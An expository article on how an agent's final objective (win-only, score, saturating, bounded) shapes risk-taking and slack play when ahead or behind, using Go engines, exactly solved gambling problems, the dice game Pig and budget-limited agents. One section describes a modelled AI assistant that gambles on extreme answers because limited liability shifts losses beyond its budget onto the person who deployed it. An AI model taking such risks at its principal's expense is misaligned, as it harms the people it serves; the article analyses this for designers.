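# How an agent's final objective shapes what it does when ahead or behind

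## Final objectives, scores and being ahead or behind

In the board game Go, the player with more points at the end wins, and the margin doesn't matter. Suppose a Go program's objective assigns 1 to every win and 0 to every loss, and the program leads by about ten points late in a game. If it then plays a series of moves that each give the opponent a point or two and finishes half a point ahead, it has lost nothing under its objective, because a win by either margin is worth 1. A human spectator might still think it had thrown away its lead. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, by half a point in May 2017, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017).

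The same thing can happen wherever an agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective) has to reach a threshold. For example, a gambler may need a fixed sum by morning, or a software agent's job may count as done once the tests pass. An agent whose objective depends only on success or failure can behave quite differently from one whose objective depends on how well it does, and the difference is greatest when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

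### Four shapes of terminal utility

An agent's *terminal utility* is the number its objective assigns to each way an episode, such as a game or a task, can end. For each action, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies each possible ending's utility by its probability under that action and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Adding a constant to every utility, or doubling them all, doesn't affect the agent's choice because the same action still has the highest total.

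Terminal utilities come in four main shapes. A *win-only utility* has one value for success and one for failure. A *score utility* rises in proportion to the final score or margin. A *saturating utility* also rises with the margin, but levels off towards a maximum for large wins and a minimum for large losses. A *mixed utility* is a win-only utility plus a smaller term for score. The table gives one example of each. The score row uses margin/20, the saturating row uses the S-shaped curve tanh(margin/10), and the mixed row adds a tenth of that curve to the win-only value.

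| Terminal utility | Lose by 20 | Lose by 1 | Win by 1 | Win by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-only | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | −1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Saturating | −0.96 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Mixed | −1.10 | −1.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 |

With a win-only utility of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that wins with probability p has an expected utility of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This rises exactly when p rises, so maximising a win-only utility means maximising the probability of winning. Silver, Huang and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained AlphaGo with these values, and with zero for every step before the end of the game.

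Suppose the four agents must choose between a certain win by 1 and a gamble with a 60% chance of winning by 20 and a 40% chance of losing by 1. The win-only agent takes the certain win, because the gamble is worth only 0.2 to it. The mixed agent does too, valuing the gamble at about 0.25 and the certain win at 1.01. The score agent gambles, valuing the gamble at 0.58 and the certain win at 0.05, and so does the saturating agent, with values of 0.54 and 0.10. A saturating utility limits how much very large margins count, but it doesn't specifically protect a win. If the choice is instead between a certain win by 5 and a gamble with a 10% chance of winning by 200 and a 90% chance of losing by 1, the score agent still gambles, but the saturating agent takes the certain win.

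Three of the agents choose a certain win by 20 over a certain win by 1, while the win-only agent has no preference.

People often confuse bounded utilities with pass-or-fail ones. A *bounded* utility has a ceiling and a floor, while a *pass-or-fail* utility has only two values. Every pass-or-fail utility is bounded, but many bounded utilities are graded. The saturating curve in the table, for example, stays between −1 and 1 but assigns a different value to every margin. An exam marked from 0 to 100 is also bounded, and a student with 60 still has something to gain from 61. A ceiling therefore does not imply that an agent has nothing left to gain once it has succeeded, unless the objective is also flat above the threshold.

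The saturating curve in the table rises by less than 0.001 between a win by 40 and a win by 60, and an agent working from rough estimates may not detect a difference that small. Whether it can detect a difference in score depends largely on where the curve is steepest. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes an engine, KataGo, that moves the centre of its score curve to the expected result before every search.

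### Go in brief

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move, but a player who fills the last empty point next to an opposing group captures that group and takes it off the board. The game ends when both players pass. Under the Chinese rules, the usual choice for programs, each player counts their stones on the board plus the empty points those stones surround, called *territory*.

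Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives a fixed bonus called *komi*, typically 7.5 points. The half point rules out a draw. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) describes a finished game on a small seven-by-seven board. Black has 21 points, and White has 28 plus a komi of 5.5, so White wins by 12.5. White could have lost six points to Black and still won, by 27.5 to 27.

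When players of unequal strength meet, the weaker one takes Black and starts with *handicap stones*, normally up to nine, on the board before White's first move. Baudiš (2011) values each extra stone at roughly 14 points in *MCTS with Information Sharing*. Komi in these games is usually only half a point, to break ties. Handicap games are useful for studying objectives because they put a program far ahead or far behind from the first move.

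### How an engine picks a move

A game of Go lasts about 150 turns, with about 250 legal moves at each, so a program can't check every continuation. Engines sample continuations instead, mostly with *Monte Carlo tree search*. Starting from the current position, the search goes through a tree of positions it has already examined, favoring promising moves but also trying some it has rarely explored. It adds one new position to the tree and plays the game out from there with quick, partly random moves. It then uses the result to update the average for every position along the path. After thousands of these passes, the engine typically plays the move it has tried most often.

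The average attached to a move is its *value estimate*. If each playout counts 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the estimate is the share of playouts won, which Go programmers call the win rate. AlphaGo also had a value network, a neural network trained to predict the winner from the position alone, and its search averaged those predictions with the playout results.

The search procedure doesn't depend on what the numbers represent, so if the programmer replaces the 1s and 0s with final margins, it maximises expected score. Either way, the engine uses estimates from a finite sample, and every estimate has some error.

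### Ahead, behind and variance

An agent is *ahead* if it can expect to finish above the threshold for success under normal play, and *behind* if it can expect to finish below it. Its *shortfall* is the amount it still needs to reach the threshold. In Go, the threshold is a margin of zero after komi.

The chance of winning depends on both the expected final margin and its *variance*, a measure of how widely the possible results spread around the expected one. KataGo's neural network predicts the mean of the final margin and its standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. If the possible margins follow a bell curve, a player expected to win by ten points wins about 98% of the time when the standard deviation is 5 points and 69% when it is 20. A player expected to lose by ten points wins about 2% of the time when the standard deviation is 5 and 31% when it is 20.

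The spread normally shrinks as a game goes on, because less is left to happen. A single point can therefore matter much more at some stages than at others. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) gives the example of a move that loses one point, which might lower the win rate by 5% early in the game and by 50% late in the game.

### Risk choice and flat signal

Agents with thresholds to reach repeatedly show two kinds of odd play. In *slack play*, an agent that is winning gives up points or quality but still wins. In *desperate play*, an agent that is losing makes long-shot or plainly bad moves. Each has two possible causes, which can produce behavior that looks the same.

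One cause is *risk choice*, where the agent takes or avoids risk because doing so raises its probability of success. A player who is ten points ahead with a standard deviation of 20 can raise the chance of winning from 69% to 88% by giving up four points to bring the standard deviation down to 5. A player who is ten points behind with a standard deviation of 5 can raise the chance of winning from 2% to 24% with an unsound attack that loses four points on average but widens the standard deviation to 20. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, explained AlphaGo's narrow win by telling reporters that the program takes what it estimates to be the most certain path to victory, "with less risk".

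The other cause is a *flat signal*: all the options have almost the same expected utility, so noise decides between them. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, give this explanation for AlphaGo's weak endgame moves. When the win rate is very high or very low, they argue, it cannot separate the best moves from inferior ones. Their own engine models the win rate as an S-shaped function of the expected margin m:

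win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−βm))

Here β sets how steep the curve is, and a higher β means more confidence in the predicted margin. The curve is steep around zero and almost level at both ends.

Some invented but typical numbers show how fast the signal fades. Set β at 0.5, and let an engine compare a good move with one that throws away a point, using 1,000 independent playouts for each. (Real searches divide their playouts less evenly.)

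- **In a close game**, where the mistake turns a half-point lead into a half-point deficit, the win rate drops from 56% to 44%. The sampling error on that comparison is about 2 percentage points, so the engine almost never picks the wrong move.
- **With a ten-point lead**, the mistake lowers the win rate from 99.3% to 98.9%. The gap is now about as large as the sampling error, and roughly one search in seven ranks the bad move higher.
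- **With a twenty-point lead**, both moves win all 1,000 of their playouts in about nine searches out of ten. The engine has nothing to choose between them on.

In the last of these cases, the mistake loses as many points as it did in the close game, but it barely affects the objective. The wasted point doesn't result from any risk calculation.

A flat signal can also lose games. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* describes handicap games in which Black's lead in points shrinks steadily while the win rate stays above 90%, until the lead is gone and the win rate suddenly flips. By then the play was no longer slack in the strict sense, because it lost the game. Baudiš, who wrote the Go engine Pachi, describes a corresponding problem for the losing side. When a losing program looks for its best winning chance, he writes, it tends to choose whichever move its random playouts misjudge most,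 which the opponent easily refutes, rather than the sophisticated trap it would ideally set.

Two tests can help tell these causes apart. The first is to make the search more accurate. An agent that gives up points through risk choice gains a measurably higher probability of success, so it should keep making the same trade. An agent that loses points to a flat signal should lose fewer of them, except where the win is so secure that the moves really are equal. The second test is to add a small reward for margin. This breaks ties, so it should remove most slack play that comes from a flat signal, while an agent that is trading points for safety should continue as long as the safety is worth enough. In the mixed utility of the table, winning by 20 instead of by 1 is worth about as much as 4 percentage points of winning probability. That is enough to settle a near-tie, but far too little to stop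 the leading player from making the trade that raised the chance of winning by 19 percentage points.

For every kind of evidence, from exactly solved dice games to language-model agents, we therefore need to establish which of the two causes it shows. The distinction matters to designers, who can fix carelessness with a better estimate or a tie-breaker but can't use either to stop an agent that gambles because gambling is its best chance of reaching the threshold.

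## What theory predicts about risk and effort

Suppose the final margin of a game follows a bell curve, with the expected margin m as its mean and the spread s as its standard deviation. The player wins if the margin comes out above zero. Zero lies m/s standard deviations below the mean, so

P(win) = Φ(m/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. Under this model, a win-only agent maximises a single number, the ratio of expected margin to spread, and it can do so by changing either part.

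### The price of variance

The table works through one choice for a losing player and one for a winning player.

| Situation | Expected margin m | Spread s | m/s | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, ordinary move | −10 | 5 | −2 | 2.3% |
| Behind, wild move | −12 | 12 | −1 | 15.9% |
| Ahead, ordinary move | 10 | 5 | 2 | 97.7% |
| Ahead, safe move | 6 | 2 | 3 | 99.9% |

The wild move lowers the average score by two points but makes a win about seven times as likely. The safe move lowers the average score by four points but cuts the chance of losing from 2.3% to 0.1%. An agent with a score utility rejects both because it considers only the average score, which falls from −10 to −12 with the wild move and from 10 to 6 with the safe move.

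Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, asks how much of its mean score a weaker sports team should sacrifice for more variance. In this model, the answer depends on the ratio m/s. The losing player in the table starts at a ratio of −2. An expected margin of −24 with a spread of 12 gives the same ratio, so the wild move is worth making if it lowers the expected margin by less than 14 points. Similarly, the leader should give up as much as six points for the safe move. For small changes, the break-even trade for each point of spread is the size of m/s. A player two standard deviations behind should give up as much as two points of expected margin to add a point of spread, and a player two standard deviations ahead should give up as much to remove one. In an even game the ratio is zero, so neither player should give up any expected margin to change the spread.

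A coin game in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust isolates this effect by giving every strategy the same expected score. The player chooses how many coins to flip, gaining a point for each head and losing one for each tail, so the expected score is always zero and a score maximiser has no reason to prefer any strategy. A player who wants to maximise the chance of winning, though, should stop flipping at a score of 6 or more and gamble heavily when behind the opponent. This player usually wins narrowly or loses badly, and the bad losses bring the average score back to zero.

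The normal model assumes that the margin is bell-shaped, that the agent knows m and s for each option, and that nobody can adjust later. The coin game breaks the last assumption because the player can react to each result, and the optimal scores end up lopsided. The bell curve is still good enough for working engines. According to Wu, KataGo's search averages its score utility over a normal distribution with the predicted mean and variance.

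### What one point is worth

The same formula shows how much an agent gains from playing carefully. One extra point of expected margin raises the chance of winning by about

φ(m/s) / s

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The next table uses a spread of 5. Its last column gives the sampling error of a win rate p that an engine estimates from 10,000 independent playouts, which is √(p(1 − p)/10,000).

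| Expected margin | Chance of winning | Value of one point (percentage points) | Sampling error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 97.7% | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 99.997% | 0.0027 | 0.0056 |

A point is worth about 3,000 times less with a 20-point lead than in an even game. Nearly every playout ends the same way at that lead, so the sampling error also shrinks, but only by a factor of about 90. As a result, one point is worth 16 times the sampling error in an even game but only about half the sampling error with a 20-point lead. The bell curve is symmetric, so the figures are the same for a player who is 10 or 20 points behind.

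An engine with a 20-point lead compares a move that keeps the lead with one that wastes a point. If it judges moves by win rate, it needs about 250,000 playouts of each before the difference between their win rates is twice its sampling error. In an even game, it needs about 300 of each. If it judges moves by average final margin, it needs about 200 of each whatever the lead, because a wasted point always lowers the average margin by one.

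Extra playouts also can't remove every kind of error. If a value network's estimate for one type of position is off by a tenth of a percentage point, it will stay off however long the search runs. That error is many times larger than the win probability added by one more point at a lead of 20 points.

The factor of 3,000 depends on the thin tails of the bell curve. The S-shaped win-rate curve that Morandin and colleagues use in SAI has thicker tails, and with the same standard deviation it gives a factor of about 350. The lead also has to be large relative to the spread for the factor to be this large. With a 20-point lead early in a game, when the spread might also be 20, each extra point still adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of winning.

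Changing the level of risk can help a player who is far behind much more than one who is far ahead. A player with a 20-point lead and a spread of 5 points in the final margin loses about 0.003% of the time, so a safer move can't add more than that to the chance of winning. An exact win-only maximiser would still give up as much as four points of margin for each point of reduction in spread, but an engine relying on 10,000 playouts could hardly detect the benefit. Slack play by an engine with a huge lead is therefore more likely to come from estimated chances of winning that barely differ between moves than from trading margin for safety. For a player 20 points behind, a wild move that gives up two points and widens the spread from 5 to 12 raises the chance of winning from 0.003% to 3.3%, which even a modest search can detect, so a long shot by an engine that is far behind may be a sound choice.

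### When the game has no dice

In a game like Go, nothing is random, so it isn't obvious what the spread measures. If a player could calculate the game to the end, there would be no spread and no conflict between the two objectives. Suppose perfect play guarantees a margin of at least 3 against any defence. A player who maximises the guaranteed margin gets at least 3 and so wins. The same argument works for any positive margin, so in an exactly solved deterministic game, score-optimal play wins whenever a win is available. (The converse fails, since a win-optimal player may settle for a margin of 1.)

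When outcomes are uncertain, a player can maximise expected score without maximising the probability of winning. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) analyses this for finite two-player games in which both players see everything and only the final score difference decides the winner. It shows that a policy that maximises the probability of winning has a different preference for uncertainty when winning than when losing. When losing, it chooses actions that lead to a higher score variance.

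Variance can't be the whole story for every possible distribution. Consider two options that both lose by ten points on average:

- **Option A** wins by 1 half the time and loses by 21 half the time. Its standard deviation is 11.
- **Option B** wins by 80 one time in ten and loses by 20 otherwise. Its standard deviation is 30.

Option B has far more variance, yet it wins only 10% of the time. The extra variance makes its wins larger rather than more frequent. The rule that a losing player should seek variance holds in the normal model because a wider bell curve always has more of its area beyond a threshold above the mean.

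Pasqualini and colleagues, who also trained a Go program to maximise score alone, extend the theory from games of chance to Go. They propose that a deterministic game behaves like a random one when a player has only approximate knowledge, with uncertainty about the position taking the place of the dice. The score variance of a move then measures how unsure the player is about where it leads.

This is a hypothesis about play, not part of the theorem, but other mathematicians have treated deterministic games the same way. In *On Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Deterministic Games with Alternate Moves*, Delattre and Fournier (2019) assume that a game with a fixed winner is one draw from a random model with certain independence properties. They use the model to build a search algorithm that chooses each simulated match optimally, in a particular sense, given the results so far.

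The comparison with dice calls for caution for two reasons. Independence is a strong assumption in Go, where one misread group of stones can distort the estimate of every continuation that includes it. The players may also differ in what they know. Both sides of a dice game face the same odds, but a stronger Go player may see at once that a wild invasion fails. The weaker engine estimates that the move has a spread of 12 and a 16% chance of winning, but its real chance against that opponent is close to zero. Baudiš makes a similar complaint that losing programs pick the moves their playouts misjudge most. The engine's estimates make the move look like a choice to take more risk, but they contain an error that a deeper search would remove, whereas no amount of search can remove the spread of a die.

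### Why an agent must track its shortfall

The expected margin m includes points that the agent has already collected. These points don't affect a score maximiser's choice, because they add the same amount to every option, but they can reverse the choice of an agent with a threshold. Suppose an agent has one move left and can take either one guaranteed point or a 10% chance of five points.

| Points still needed | Success if it takes the certain point | Success if it gambles |
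|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 to 5 | 0% | 10% |
| 6 or more | 0% | 0% |

The score maximiser always takes the certain point, since it is worth 1 and the gamble is worth only 0.5 on average. The win-only agent takes the certain point when it needs one point and gambles when it needs between two and five. In the top and bottom rows, its choice makes no difference to its chance of winning. The shortfall alone therefore determines which of the two causes of odd play applies.

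A win-only agent that can't observe its shortfall has to use the same rule in all four rows. If it needs one point half the time and five points the other half, its best rule is to always take the certain point, which succeeds 50% of the time. An agent that knows its shortfall succeeds 55% of the time.

This causes trouble for standard reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and reward. Its usual model is the *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. To maximise expected total reward, an agent normally needs to know only the current state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, note that for many other objectives, no policy that uses only the current state is optimal. A policy could use the full history instead, but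 learning one can be intractable.

Their remedy is to add one number to the state, which they call the *stock*. It starts at a value c₀ that the designer picks, and after each reward r it changes from c to

(c + r) / γ

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose value. With no discounting, γ is 1 and the stock is simply a running total. A designer who wants an agent to reach 20 points can set c₀ to −20. After the agent has earned 12, its stock is −8, which is its shortfall with a minus sign. If γ is 0.9, the stock is −8.9 instead, because later points count for less and the agent needs more of them. Dividing by γ never changes a negative number into a positive one, so the test for success remains the same: the stock plus all future discounted reward must reach zero.

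Ávila Pires and colleagues assume that the expected size of each reward is bounded. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for their method to work on tasks of finite length, and sufficient conditions for endless tasks with discounting. They also trained an agent on the Atari game Pong with the stock as an input. They could get the same trained agent to finish on various specific scores by changing the starting stock.

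A related result covers agents that must reach a target before they fail. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, divide the possible states into a target set, a "cemetery" set where the process ends in failure, and everything in between. An investor might want to reach a certain wealth without falling below a baseline, for example, or an aircraft might have to reach its destination without a collision. Let V(x) be the highest achievable probability of success from state x. It satisfies

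- V(x) = 1 in the target set,
- V(x) = 0 in the cemetery set,
- V(x) = the largest expected value of V at the next state, over all available actions, everywhere else.

This is the ordinary equation for maximising expected reward, with a single reward of 1 for reaching the target. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that some policy achieves the maximum by always taking the same action in a given state, regardless of the time or earlier events. Their theorem requires the process to end in finite time under every policy that chooses actions based on the current state and time. It also places technical conditions on the available actions and on how smoothly the transition probabilities depend on states and actions.

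The two papers are compatible because the investor's state includes current wealth, which determines the shortfall. With a deadline, the state must also include the time left. In certain unfavorable betting games, the best policy is *bold play*, which stakes just enough to reach the goal with one win, or everything if the investor has less than that.

### Uncertain targets

So far the agent has known exactly where its threshold lies. When it doesn't, a win-only objective can lead to the same behaviour as a graded one. The decision theorists Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi, and later Robert Bordley with LiCalzi, showed that an agent maximising a bounded, increasing utility behaves as if it were maximising its chance of beating a target it doesn't know.

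The proof is short. Rescale the utility U so that it runs from 0 for the worst results to 1 for the best. A function that climbs from 0 to 1 has the same form as a cumulative probability, so there is a random target T for which U(x) is the probability that T is at most x. If T is independent of the agent's result X, then

expected utility = P(X ≥ T)

On an exam marked from 0 to 100, a student who values every mark equally makes the same choices as one who only wants to pass and whose pass mark will be drawn at random from that range. With a random pass mark, a mark of 60 passes with probability 60% and a mark of 61 with probability 61%, so each extra mark adds the same amount to the chance of passing.

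A win-only utility is the special case in which the agent is certain of the target. The saturating curve used earlier, tanh(margin/10), corresponds to a target centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The mixed utility corresponds to a 91% chance that the target is exactly zero and a 9% chance that it comes from the wider distribution above.

All of these agents therefore maximise a probability of success, and what separates them is how precisely the target is fixed. If the target follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation b, the normal model becomes

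P(success) = Φ(m / √(s² + b²))

When b is zero, this is the win-only formula. As b grows, the spread of the result matters less relative to the spread of the target, and the agent's choices approach those of a score maximiser. The next table applies the formula to the wild and safe moves from the start of the section.

| Target spread b | Behind: ordinary move | Behind: wild move | Ahead: ordinary move | Ahead: safe move |
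|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 17.8% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| 10 | 18.6% | 22.1% | 81.4% | 72.2% |
| 20 | 31.4% | 30.3% | 68.6% | 61.7% |

The agent stops making the safe move once the target spread b passes about 2.8 points, but it keeps making the wild move until b reaches about 15.7. When b is 5 or 10, it therefore gambles when behind, like the win-only agent, but won't give up points for safety when ahead, like the score maximiser. The two cutoffs differ partly because the wild move adds far more variance for each point lost.

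Uncertainty about the target also restores much of the signal. With s at 5 and b at 10, a point at a lead of 20 is worth about one-fifth as much as in an even game, compared with 1/3,000 as much when the target is certain.

The equivalence concerns choices and doesn't require the agent to hold any belief about a target. The equivalence holds only if the target is independent of what the agent does, and it covers a pure score utility only as a limiting case, because that utility has no ceiling or floor. Within those limits, pass-or-fail and bounded graded objectives don't differ in kind. How much they differ in practice depends on how wide the graded part of the utility is compared with the spread of the results.

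### Budgets that can run out

An agent can also face a threshold that its designer never wrote into the objective. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that maximises total reward over a fixed number of steps, its *horizon*. Each reward also adds to or subtracts from a budget. If the budget reaches zero, the process stops and the agent earns nothing more.

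Under the rule, an agent that runs out of budget loses all its future reward, which favors caution. But it can never lose more than the budget it has left, so it ignores the part of any loss beyond that. This second effect, which Jarne Ornia and colleagues call *limited liability*, favors gambling.

Their running example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. It can respond in three ways:

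- **Asking for more detail** always earns 1.
- **A moderate answer** earns 10 with probability 90% and −20 with probability 10%, an average of 7.
- **An extreme answer**, one in great depth, earns 10 with probability 95% and −100 with probability 5%, an average of 4.5.

The moderate answer has the best average result. But when the budget is 10 and one round remains, the assistant can lose at most 10 from either bad outcome. The moderate answer is then worth 8 to it and the extreme answer 9, so it gives the extreme answer. The extreme answer is also worth more in the last round at every other budget below 50.

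The assistant does better to ask for detail and build up satisfaction slowly only when many rounds remain. Raising the budget from 10 to 21, just enough to survive a loss of 20, takes eleven rounds of asking. The extreme answer covers most of that distance in one round, which saves about 60 points but carries a 5% risk of ending the conversation. Future rounds are worth about 7 points each, so the risk outweighs the saving only when roughly 180 or more rounds remain. In the optimal policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the agent stops choosing the risky action somewhere between horizons of 100 and 200.

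Their general theorems give the following pattern.

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Small budget** | Risk-seeking | Cautious |
| **Large budget** | Risk-neutral | Risk-neutral |

"Risk-seeking" here means choosing the action with the best expected gains while ignoring the size of its possible losses. The theorem guarantees this in the final step as the budget approaches zero, and earlier only if the difference in possible gains is large enough compared with future rewards. "Cautious" means choosing the action with the highest probability of survival. This requires the safest action to have a large enough survival advantage at low budgets, and the required advantage shrinks as the horizon grows. "Risk-neutral" means choosing the action with the best average reward. The agent does this at any horizon when its budget is above a threshold, which falls as the end approaches.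 The lemma on large budgets proves that the agent is risk-neutral there, although one summary sentence in the paper associates large budgets with caution.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume a single resource that changes in discrete steps and an agent that knows all the probabilities and rewards and optimises perfectly, so a flat signal plays no part in their results. The assistant's last-round gamble is purely a choice about risk, and a more accurate calculation would lead to the same choice. The gamble comes from the floor at zero, below which all losses are equal for the agent. It doesn't come from a pass-or-fail objective, because the assistant's rewards are graded.

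If the extreme answer goes wrong and incurs a penalty of 100 when the assistant has a budget of 10, the assistant loses only 10, and its principal, the person who deployed it, may bear the other 90. Raising the penalty to 1,000 doesn't change the assistant's choice, because it still loses only 10. The designer can instead raise the reward for an outcome that the dangerous action never produces. In the example, if the reward for asking for detail rose from 1 to more than 9, the assistant would ask in that last round. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that when every available action can lead to the bad outcome, no adjustment of the rewards is sure to prevent it.

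## Betting and dice games solved exactly

Mathematicians have worked out the best policy exactly for a few simple games of chance. A player who follows such a policy makes no estimation errors, so any extra risk they take must come from the objective.

### Reaching a target at bad odds

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed the classic case, in which a gambler needs a fixed sum and has only part of it, in their book *Inequalities for Stochastic Processes*. In the story that goes with the problem, retold by Shepp (2009), she owes the money to the mafia and will die if she doesn't repay it, so ending just short of the target is no better for her than ending with nothing.

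Suppose a gambler has $50 and needs $100. Her only bet is on red at American roulette, which pays even money and wins with probability 18/38. She plays until she has $100 or nothing. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* compares bold play, which stakes all she has or what she still needs, whichever is less, with timid play, which stakes $1 every time.

Starting from $50, bold play is a single bet, so it succeeds 47.4% of the time. For timid play with a starting fortune x and a target a, the chance of success is

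((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1)

where p is the chance of winning each bet and q is 1 − p. With these numbers it comes to about 0.5%. The same formula covers other fixed stakes if x and a are measured in stakes instead of dollars. The last column of the table swaps the odds, so that the gambler wins each bet with probability 20/38.

| Fixed stake | Reaches $100 at 18/38 | Reaches $100 at 20/38 |
|---|---|---|
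| $50 | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| $25 | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| $10 | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| $5 | 25.9% | 74.1% |
| $1 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

With an 18/38 chance of winning each bet, the gambler loses an average of 5.3 cents per dollar staked. The single $50 bet therefore costs her $2.63 on average, while timid play, which lasts about 940 bets on average, costs her $49.49. She always finishes with either $100 or nothing, so her chance of success is her average final fortune divided by 100. She maximises that chance by staking as little money in total as she can before the game ends.

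When the gambler has a 20/38 chance of winning each bet, every dollar staked gains 5.3 cents on average, so she wants to stake as much in total as possible, and small bets let her keep playing. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, credits Ross with proving that staking one unit each time is optimal when the odds are favorable and stakes must be whole numbers. If the casino accepts arbitrarily small stakes, she can get her chance of success as close to 100% as she likes.

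A gambler who maximises her expected fortune, with no target and no obligation to play, does the opposite in both games. At bad odds she doesn't bet, because every bet lowers her average fortune. At good odds she stakes everything every time. If she starts with $50, her expected fortune after ten bets is about $84, but she has a 99.8% chance of ending with nothing.

Whether to be bold depends on the odds as well as on how close the target is. With $75 and bad odds, the gambler would reach $100 only 7% of the time by making $1 bets. Bold play stakes $25 and, if that loses, the remaining $50, which succeeds 72% of the time. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* studies two players who bet against each other when the odds favor one of them. It describes an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, in which the disadvantaged player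 is bold and the favored player is timid. This fits the normal model's result that a player who expects to lose should look for more spread.

### Small bets in a bold plan

Siegrist shows that a strategy is optimal if the gambler can never improve her chances by making one different bet and then going back to the strategy. Bold play meets this condition at every fortune when p is at most one half, so it is optimal in that case.

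Siegrist proves that infinitely many other strategies have the same chance of success as bold play. For example, a gambler with $60 could stake $10, instead of the $40 that bold play requires, as part of a plan to reach $100 without dropping below $50. If she does fall to $50, she stakes it all. An observer who saw only the $10 bet could mistake her for a cautious player.

A limit on stakes can make the boldest allowed bet a mistake. Suppose the target is $100, the casino accepts at most $30 a bet, and the gambler has $49. If she stakes $30 and loses, she has $19. Three wins in a row then take her to $38, $68 and $98, so she needs a fourth. If she stakes $29 and loses, she has $20, and three wins in a row take her to $40, $70 and $100. If she wins the first bet, she needs one more win in either case. When the chance of winning each bet is low enough, avoiding the need for a fourth win makes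 $29 the better stake.

Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth discovered this effect, and Schweinsberg explains and extends it. At any unfavorable odds, the boldest allowed stake is sometimes wrong if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target. Bold play remains optimal if the limit is 1/3, 1/4 or any smaller fraction of the form 1/n, where n is a whole number. So at bad odds, a gambler who cares only about reaching the target shouldn't always take as much risk as possible, because the best stake depends on which later fortunes can reach the target.

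### A dice game with an opponent

In the dice game Pig, the first player to reach a set target, usually 100 points, wins, so a player has to consider how many points both they and their opponent still need. On each turn, a player rolls a die as many times as they like, adding rolls of 2 to 6 to a turn total. The die passes to the opponent when the player either stops, or *holds*, and banks the turn total, or rolls a 1 and loses it. Points banked on earlier turns are safe.

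Three numbers describe the position: the points a that the player to move still needs, the points b that the opponent needs, and the turn total t. Let v(a, b, t) be the player's chance of winning when both sides play as well as possible. The two options are worth

- hold: 1 − v(b, a − t, 0)
- roll: ⅙ × [1 − v(b, a, 0)] + ⅙ × [v(a, b, t + 2) + … + v(a, b, t + 6)]

The value of the position is the larger of the two, or 1 once t is at least a. A player must roll at least once, so only the second line applies when t is zero.

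These equations are circular, because both players can roll a 1 and return the game to the same scores. Todd Neller and Clifton Presser, who first computed optimal play, started with rough values and updated them repeatedly until they converged. In *A non-iterative algorithm for generalized Pig games*, Crocce and Mordecki (2018) avoid this repetition by solving the game backwards from the finish, which is possible because banked points never decrease. Each pair of scores then leaves only two unknown values to find. They also note that the chance of winning depends on the points each side still needs, not on the original target, so a 200-point game in which both players have at least 100 is the same as a 100-point game.

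### Most points or most wins

A player who wants the most points per turn can ignore both scores. One more roll loses the turn total t with probability 1/6 and otherwise adds 4 points on average, so the expected change is

(5/6) × 4 − (1/6) × t = (20 − t)/6

The expected gain from rolling again is positive when the turn total is below 20 and negative when it is above 20, so the player should stop at 20 or more. This rule averages 8.14 points per turn, even though the player scores on only about 38% of turns.

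Crocce and Mordecki (2018), in *Optimal minimax strategy in a dice game*, computed the policy most likely to win a 200-point game, which has about four million states. When both scores are low, this policy also stops at about 20, because the finish is so far away that the best way to win is to collect points as fast as possible. The two objectives hardly conflict at this stage.

As the opponent's score rises, the win-only policy takes more risk, because fewer turns remain. Suppose the opponent has 198, and the player started the turn with 160 and has a turn total of 20. The opponent has a 5/6 chance of winning on their next turn. The player's chance of winning is about 7% if they hold and about 39% if they keep rolling for the last 20 points. Rolling on lowers the turn's average score from 20 points to about 16, so a player who maximises points per turn would hold.

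Once the opponent has 187, the optimal policy never holds short of the target, whatever the player's own score. A short calculation explains the cutoff. An opponent who needs 13 points can get them in a single turn 51.4% of the time, while one who needs 14 can do so 49.2% of the time. Let R be the player's chance of rolling all the points still needed without a 1. Rolling on wins immediately with probability R. A player who holds will need those same points later, and gets each further attempt only if the opponent fails first. With the opponent on 187, all the later attempts together are worth at most

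R × (0.486 + 0.486² + …) ≈ 0.95R

which is less than R. With the opponent on 186, the same sum comes to 1.03R, so holding can sometimes be better.

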